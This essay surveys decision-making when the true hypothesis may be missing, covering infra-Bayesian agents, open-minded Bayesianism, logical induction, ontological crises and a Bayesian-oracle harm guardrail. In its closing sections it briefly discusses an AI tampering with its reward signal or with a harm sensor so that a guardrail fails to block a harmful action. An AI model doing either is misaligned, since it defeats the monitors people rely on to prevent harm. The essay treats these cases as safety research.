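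The argument assumes that the players do not randomise. If Ingrid chose each answer by flipping a coin, she would be right half the time under every distribution in her set, so the worst case for betting would be a gain of 5 cents. Bob could protect himself in the same way. Diffractor and Vanessa use deterministic policies throughout, partly because randomising assumes a source of random bits that nothing else in the world can read. Flipping a coin would not help against an Omega that could also predict the coin.

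### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent that updates its credal set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each member separately, may drop a plan it had good reason to make. In an example from the 2020 post, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

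The best plan is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows, which has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Naming the side the coin shows would earn 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the coin lands heads and the agent simply updates each environment, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

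To stay consistent, the agent has to remember what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Since it would have said "tails", that branch contributes 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

| Answer when the coin shows heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

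With these amounts included, "tails" is again the better answer. The infra-Bayesian update therefore replaces each distribution μ with a scaled measure λμ and an offset *b*, and values a reward function *f* at λ𝔼[*f*] + *b*. When the agent observes an event *L*, the update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)f)\big)$$

The measure keeps only the part of μ in which *L* happens, without scaling it back up, so it still reflects how probable each member of the set made the observation. The expected reward from the branches that *L* rules out goes into the offset. A final step rescales every member in the same way. The agent therefore ranks its remaining options after the observation as it ranked the corresponding plans before it. If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every option and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

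### What the learning theorems guarantee

Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves guarantees for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and sees an outcome. Each arm has a fixed credal set that the agent doesn't know. In each round, an adversary may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.

In one of Kosoy's examples, a town sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. A hypothesis fixes the average total and leaves the split open. The agent learns the total from experience and chooses timings that work acceptably for any split.

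The usual measure of success is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knew the environment. Here the comparison is with someone who knows the right credal sets but not what the adversary will pick from them. If *v* is the best worst-case reward per round that this person could secure, then after *T* rounds

$$\text{regret}=T\,v-\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}]$$

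For a broad class of such problems, Kosoy gives an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, *T*. With a hundred times as many rounds, total regret grows about tenfold, so the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. This regret is measured against a weaker standard than usual, because the agent only has to match what it could have guaranteed, even if the adversary turns out to be harmless.

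In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extend the theory to tasks with many steps, such as a robot's work among people whose behaviour it can describe only loosely. They count a hypothesis as true if, after every possible history and for every action, the environment's actual distribution lies in the set the hypothesis allows. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an algorithm with low regret earns at least about as much as the most favourable of them guarantees. They accept this weaker standard because, in some problems of this kind, any learner's regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

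These results concern how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case in which an agent can achieve square-root regret in polynomial time, meaning that computation grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The arms and outcomes in this case are points in two balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. The agent need not learn all the equations, since it can ignore possibilities that the adversary never uses. But small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle), make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve many problems widely believed to have none. In most of their hard cases, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis could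 not efficiently find the best arm. In another case, finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

### Experiments with a trapped arm

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds a small infra-Bayesian agent and compares it with Bayesian ones. In the main test, the agent chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a 1,000 loss.

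All the agents have the same prior over which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agents also start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world being safe or risky. The "greedy" Bayesian always picks the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
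| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm, which would give each pull an expected loss of 9.6. If so, the median infra-Bayesian agent pulled that arm once, and the median Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times. Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

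The experiment shows that an agent without a prior on risk can match a Bayesian whose prior is right. But it tests a wrong prior rather than an unconceived hypothesis, because every agent's hypothesis space included the risky worlds from the start. If Aryal and colleagues had left those worlds out of the infra-Bayesian agent's set, its worst case would have been a safe world, and it would have had no reason to avoid the higher-reward arm.

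### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. Each round on the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 rounds on that arm. The agent incurred this regret by guarding against a danger that was nearly always absent.

The infra-Bayesian agent is similarly cautious in another of Aryal and colleagues' tests. One arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism sets both probabilities afresh each round. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It never switches, even if the first arm keeps giving more reward, because that arm's probability might drop once the agent switches. This makes sense against an opponent, but the agent can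 miss a lot of reward if the probabilities don't depend on its choices.

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. A common objection is that nobody plans for the worst case in ordinary life. A person might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but this is a poor basis for deciding what to do today. Infra-Bayesians reply that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses, and one of them can set a low upper bound on the probability of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly.

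This reply is sound, but it means the designer has to decide what the hypotheses leave open. In the trap experiment, the designers put the safe and risky worlds in one hypothesis without weights, and the agent stayed cautious. If they had made the worlds separate hypotheses with weights, the agent would have acted as a Bayesian and needed a prior again. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore avoids an arbitrary probability of risk, but the designer still has to choose which uncertainties get probabilities.

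### Does the truth still have to be in the hypothesis space?

An infra-Bayesian agent still needs its hypothesis space to contain the truth, though in a weaker sense. On AXRP, Kosoy said that the agent will learn and exploit a hypothesis "if the real world happens to be inside some of those sets". Kosoy and Pathak assume that the hypothesis space contains a true hypothesis, but one that only partly specifies the environment. This is much easier to satisfy than realizability. The set of all distributions, for example, is a hypothesis that is true of every world. But it rules nothing out, so its worst case is the worst that could ever happen and it guarantees nothing, which is why the agent needs a true hypothesis that is also informative.

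Partial hypotheses would be unnecessary if an agent could learn the exact truth without simulating it, as in the graph example from Gelb's reader. Kosoy and Pathak's case, in which planning is easy but learning is hard, also shows that a hypothesis can be harder to learn than to use. But Kosoy replied to the reader that people must also be able to specify the hypothesis space without already knowing how the universe works, so it has to be very broad. The graph example has only two hypotheses, both supplied by somebody who knew that one of them was true.

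*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) examines how much a partial truth helps. One of its examples shows that a rough hypothesis can be useful. Suppose something bad happens to an agent in every round whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by any square above 1, such as 4 or 9. A classical learner whose hypotheses are all simple finite-state machines can have low regret on every hypothesis and still act foolishly whenever it meets this pattern, because all its hypotheses make the pattern extremely improbable.

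An infra-Bayesian learner could have the hypothesis that nothing bad happens in rounds divisible by 4 or 9, with all other rounds left open. This is true of the square-free pattern but describes it only partly. The hypothesis allows bad events in two thirds of the rounds, while the pattern has them in about 61%. An adversary would accept having fewer bad events if the pattern made the agent act foolishly every time. A learner with low worst-case regret on this hypothesis therefore cannot have that weakness.

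The protection fails when the agent could do much better than its hypotheses guarantee. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of 0.4 a round, but the agent could get 0.9. An agent that throws away the extra 0.5 every round has no regret by the infra-Bayesian measure. Matolcsi imagines an agent that knows hot stoves burn and expects everything else to go as badly as possible. When the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, none of its hypotheses explains so much good luck. Its guarantees then no longer constrain what it does, so it has no reason to avoid touching the stove.

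Adding hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of the world is on average doesn't fully solve the problem, whichever period the average covers. If the period is fixed, a world in which runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer, like the doubling coin, will eventually violate every such hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, some hypotheses take too long to test. The agent might have to spend half its life touching stoves to find out whether they turn things to gold in the second half. Matolcsi concluded that the guarantees were "pretty weak" but still an improvement on the classical ones. The later regret bounds show how fast an agent can learn, but they use the same measure of regret, so they don't solve this problem either.

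An agent can also learn a partial regularity without partial hypotheses. As Matolcsi reports, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that an agent with the universal prior learns to predict the even bits of a sequence in which they are always 0, even if the odd bits are uncomputable. When Matolcsi wrote, it was an open question whether this still holds if the even bits are only usually 0. Neither case requires a special theorem for an infra-Bayesian agent that has the regularity among its hypotheses. If its hypotheses include neither that regularity nor one close enough to it, the agent is not guaranteed to learn it.

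## The view that hypotheses must be added along the way, and what then happens to goals

If nobody can be sure of putting a useful truth into an agent's hypothesis space at the start, the agent may have to accept new hypotheses as people think of them. Wenmackers and Romeijn, who devised the case of the food inspector, worked out a way for a Bayesian to do this, which they called open-minded Bayesianism. Their agent has a list of explicit hypotheses and a catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories formulated so far is true. They took the catch-all from the philosopher Abner Shimony, who proposed it in 1970.

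### Shaving a theory off the catch-all

When somebody formulates a new theory, the agent moves some probability from the catch-all to that theory, a step that Earman called "shaving off". Suppose that, leaving the catch-all aside, the agent gives two theories probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and decides that a new theory should get 0.2. It multiplies the old probabilities by 0.8, which makes them 0.48 and 0.32. The three probabilities now sum to one, and the first theory is still 1.5 times as probable as the second.

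Keeping this ratio fixed determines how much probability each old theory loses, but the rule is disputed. If the new theory is an improved version of the first, it may seem better to take the whole 0.2 from the first, leaving both old theories at 0.4. The philosophers Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued that fixed ratios cannot be a general rule, because thinking of a new possibility can change how the old ones compare. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should Your Beliefs Change When Your Awareness Grows*, writes that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how beliefs should change with new evidence, but no satisfactory account of how they should change with new possibilities.

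In one version of open-minded Bayesianism, the agent gives the new hypothesis a backdated prior and then recalculates its probabilities from the evidence it already has. If the inspector gives equal priors to the careful kitchen, the careless kitchen and the contaminated strips, her five positive tests favour contamination over carelessness by 3,125 to 1. The old evidence therefore supports the new hypothesis, as it did with Mercury.

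### Can the unknown have a probability?

Critics object that nobody can say how probable the catch-all is, or how probable it makes the evidence, because it covers every theory that nobody has thought of yet. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability". Wenmackers and Romeijn agreed, so they either used symbols without values for both probabilities or left the catch-all out and compared only the explicit theories.

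de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that one can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to spell out its content. Imagine someone who has never heard of short stories and receives a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature. They may reasonably think that it is probably neither a novel nor a book of poems, though they can't say what else it might be. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has a reason to expect the current ones to fail too. Ordinary hypotheses can also be hard to assess. A person with no training in physics may have no idea how to compare two named theories of quantum gravity, and yet nobody bans such theories from Bayesian models.

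These examples show that an agent can give a catch-all hypothesis a reasonable probability. They help less with prediction, because the physicist's record of failed theories doesn't show what the next experiment will find if the current theories are false. So an agent that reserves some probability for unconceived hypotheses may still have to predict from the ones it already has.

### Why adding the truth may not be enough

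*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that an agent's predictions can fail to converge on the true probabilities even after somebody adds the true hypothesis. If new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, the agent becomes an ordinary Bayesian with the truth in its hypothesis space, and the usual convergence theorems apply. But false hypotheses may keep arriving forever, and some may be overfitted, meaning that their makers tailored them to the data already observed.

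Ten flips of a fair coin show the danger. Any particular sequence of ten results has a probability of 1/1,024 if the coin is fair. A theory that somebody builds afterwards to fit the sequence gives it a probability of 1, so the evidence favours that theory by 1,024 to 1. With a prior of only 0.01, against 0.99 for the fair coin, its probability becomes

$$\frac{0.01\times 1}{0.01\times 1+0.99\times \tfrac{1}{1024}}\approx 0.91$$

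Under the universal prior, such a theory would have needed a longer program to achieve its fit, and so would have had a lower prior. An open-minded agent has no rule that penalizes theories in this way unless somebody supplies one.

Earman had worried that successive theories would get ever smaller shares of the catch-all, until a new one had almost no chance. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that even these shrinking shares can be large enough for new hypotheses to keep distorting the agent's predictions. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent starts with probability one half on that hypothesis and one half on the catch-all. Each newcomer takes half of what the catch-all has left. It fits all the flips so far perfectly, gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the next flip, and treats later flips as fair. The prior halves with each newcomer, but the probability of the data under the fair-coin hypothesis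 halves with each flip. If the *i*-th newcomer arrives *i* + 4 flips after the one before, its probability on arrival is at least 80%, and the agent gives heads a probability above 70% on the next flip. This happens with each newcomer, so the agent's predictions never settle at one half, although the true hypothesis has been on its list from the start.

### A newcomer that has to earn its credit

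To fix this, Sterkenburg and de Heide give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting past data. Using a technique from online learning theory, they treat it as if it had predicted everything so far exactly as well as the agent did. Its starting probability is then the prior that the agent assigns it. The theory built to fit ten flips would start at 0.01 rather than 0.91, and would lose probability if its later predictions were poor.

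The catch-all must also have a definite probability, so that the priors of new hypotheses have a fixed total. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, under these rules, once somebody has formulated the true hypothesis, the agent's probabilities for the next observation converge to the true ones with probability one. The loss bound for Bayesian mixtures also still holds, but only from the moment a hypothesis is added, so the agent cannot recover what it lost before then.

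The drawback of this rule is that old evidence no longer supports new theories. When the inspector first suspects that the strips are contaminated, her five earlier positive tests don't make the idea more probable. If she gives contamination a prior of 0.1, it stays at 0.1 until she tests more dishes, and three more positive results would raise it to about 0.93. She can easily test a few more dishes, but general relativity would lose the support it gets from explaining Mercury's orbit, which had been measured before the theory was proposed. The rule doesn't distinguish a theory fitted to old data from one that explains them, so neither gains support from those data.

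The theorem is also weaker than the classical result for ordinary Bayesians, because it covers only the next observation rather than all future events together. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the stronger result holds here too. Their agent also has no rule for deciding when it needs a new hypothesis, and it has to accept whatever somebody proposes.

### Where the new theories come from

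Open-minded Bayesianism deals with theories after somebody has thought of them. Bayes' rule cannot produce new hypotheses, and Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, points out that it doesn't give the existing ones their meaning either. Wu concludes that a Bayesian system needs some other process to produce new ideas, not that it can never acquire them.

Part of that process can happen within a fixed language. Wu cites the psychologist Amy Perfors's distinction between a latent hypothesis space, which contains everything a learner could express, and an explicit one, which contains what the learner has considered. The latent space of a programming language contains every program from the start, but searching it can still give the learner a hypothesis it could not use before. This reduces the conflict with Hutter's claim that the hypothesis space never needs updating, because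 the latent space may stay fixed while the explicit one grows.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, works this way. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable set of probabilities can be consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A Bayesian agent that only updates on each new proof therefore has no correct hypothesis to converge on, and its beliefs can swing wildly.

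A logical inductor treats its probabilities as prices in a market. The traders are reasonably fast programs that bet on statements, and each day another one joins from an endless list. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If its probabilities kept showing a pattern of errors that a fast program could detect, some trader would eventually exploit it, so the inductor has to correct the pattern. New traders start with a limited budget and no winnings from earlier days, much as in Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair. Nobody has to invent the traders, because the list already includes every program of the permitted kind, but a useful one may be so far down the list that it joins very late.

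### When a goal refers to things that no longer exist

An agent that changes its hypotheses may also change its ontology, the kinds of objects and properties it uses to describe the world. If its designers defined its goal in the old terms, the agent has to work out what the goal means in the new ones. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, designers might give an agent a model of classical physics and tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to a quantum model with no atoms among its basic objects, its goal is no longer defined.

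One way out is to define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, as AIXI does with its reward signal, because the inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with it. de Blanc instead looks for a map φ that translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If *U* is the old utility function, which assigns a value to each old state, the value of a new state *s* is the average

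$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{o}\varphi(o\mid s)\,U(o)$$

A second map runs in the opposite direction. A program adjusts both maps until each model, translated through them, predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It believes that the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. Then it learns that there are five. The best map that the program found in ten runs was:

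| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and the other cells get 0, so the agent walks to the end of the corridor, as expected. This works because the agent can see when it is at an end. But the designers might have wanted it to stand three steps from the left wall. In the new model that is cell 4, but in the old model it was also the right end, so the old utility function does not distinguish between the two goals.

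The translation of the middle cell is arbitrary. If the original goal was to stand in the old cell 2, the middle cell is worth 0.503, so the agent prefers it to a coin flip between the new cell 2, worth 1, and the left end, worth 0. But the corridor is symmetrical, so the mirror image of de Blanc's map fits the two models equally well. Under that map the middle cell is worth 0.496, and the agent prefers the coin flip. The method gives no reason to choose either map. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models.

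### Concepts that survive a change of model

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people seldom face such a crisis because everything humans value seems to belong to high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. Someone who wants a warm room doesn't define warmth by the movement of atoms, so the discovery of quantum mechanics doesn't change what they want. This is reassuring about changes in fundamental physics, but Demski and Garrabrant say in a footnote that they would also like to know what happens to values when the high-level model changes radically.

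Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when a concept is certain to carry over. They consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers, whatever variable Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this exactly when her variable Λ is a natural latent, which means that it meets two conditions:

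$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

Under the left equation, called mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Λ is known. Under the right equation, called redundancy, Λ can be worked out from either set of observations alone. Together these conditions are sufficient, because information in both sets has to pass through whatever variable Bob uses to connect them. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from each.

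The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Two well-separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, so one can measure it in either. Given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion provides no further information about the other. De Blanc's temperature-controlling agent might therefore keep its goal through the change to quantum physics if the goal referred to temperature itself. The conditions need only hold approximately, because the theorem still holds with small errors.

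However, natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem requires the two models to agree about the observations. An agent often adopts a new model because its predictions differ from the old one's. In de Blanc's corridor, an agent starting at the left end expects to see the right end after three steps under the old model and after four under the new one. Wentworth and Lorell also note that separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal representations, many of which people can interpret. This suggests that concepts tend to converge, but it doesn't test whether an AI system's goal survives when the system changes its model.

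### Plans made before a possibility came to mind

New hypotheses can also undermine an agent's commitments. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best under its prior, even when later observations make another action look better. This can help against opponents who predict its behaviour, but it is risky if the prior left out a hypothesis.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate the risk with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice's opponent predicts her perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash. She plans to dare whatever happens, since an opponent who foresees this will swerve. Then she sees the opponent dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents are "crazy" and dare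 regardless.

If Alice ignores the new thought, she crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what probability *p* she should have given to a crazy opponent at the start, and then picks the plan that would have been best. Always daring has an expected value of −10*p*, and swerving when the opponent dares has a value of −1, so she should swerve if *p* is above 1/10. But a normal opponent can foresee this and dare, making her think of crazy opponents and swerve, which leaves her with −1 instead of 0.

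Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always follow the plan its revised prior recommends and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the revised plan and accept the risk. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong summary that Demski edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The conflict in the game is a formal result, but Macé and colleagues studied the game because of a conjecture that advanced AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of the relevant possibilities.

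### A safety guarantee that depends on the true theory

A missing hypothesis matters most when people rely on the agent's probabilities to prevent harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if a plausible theory gives it too high a probability of causing harm. The paper compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is always at least as high as the correct one.

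To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

$$\alpha<\delta\,P(\text{true theory}),$$

where *P* is the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the plausible set at all times. The highest forecast of harm in the set is then never below the true probability. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01, for instance, 95% confidence requires α below 0.0005. If the true theory is missing, its prior is zero, no positive α satisfies the condition and the guarantee disappears.

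The guardrail would still produce numbers, but the theories that best predict the data may be wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues give an example with two theories. In one, the harm variable records whether harm has occurred, and in the other it records whether a sensor has reported harm. The two make identical predictions as long as the sensor works. If the plausible set contains both theories, the guardrail can treat tampering with the sensor as harmful. If the designers had thought only of the second theory, the guardrail would not reject an action that disabled the sensor and then caused harm.

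If somebody instead adds the true theory late, with a probability of 0.001, the proof can restart from that moment with 0.001 in place of the prior, as long as no further theories arrive. For 95% confidence, α must then be below 0.00005, a tenth of the earlier limit, so a guardrail with the old setting may no longer be cautious enough. The new guarantee also does not cover actions that the guardrail has already allowed. If overfitted theories keep arriving with credit for old data, they can push the true theory out of the plausible set, as they did with the fair coin. Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule would limit this, because new theories would share a fixed total prior and get no credit for old data.

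Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. With a very small α, the agent rarely died, but the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent collected little reward. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of the most dangerous actions. The agent's hypothesis space contained the true reward rule in every run, so the test shows how much reward the agent loses to caution when that assumption holds, but not what happens when it fails.

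They list the need for a complete true theory as an open problem and suggest looking for bounds that require only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds would bring the guardrail closer to infra-Bayesianism, but somebody would still have to think of the relevant story before the harm occurred.
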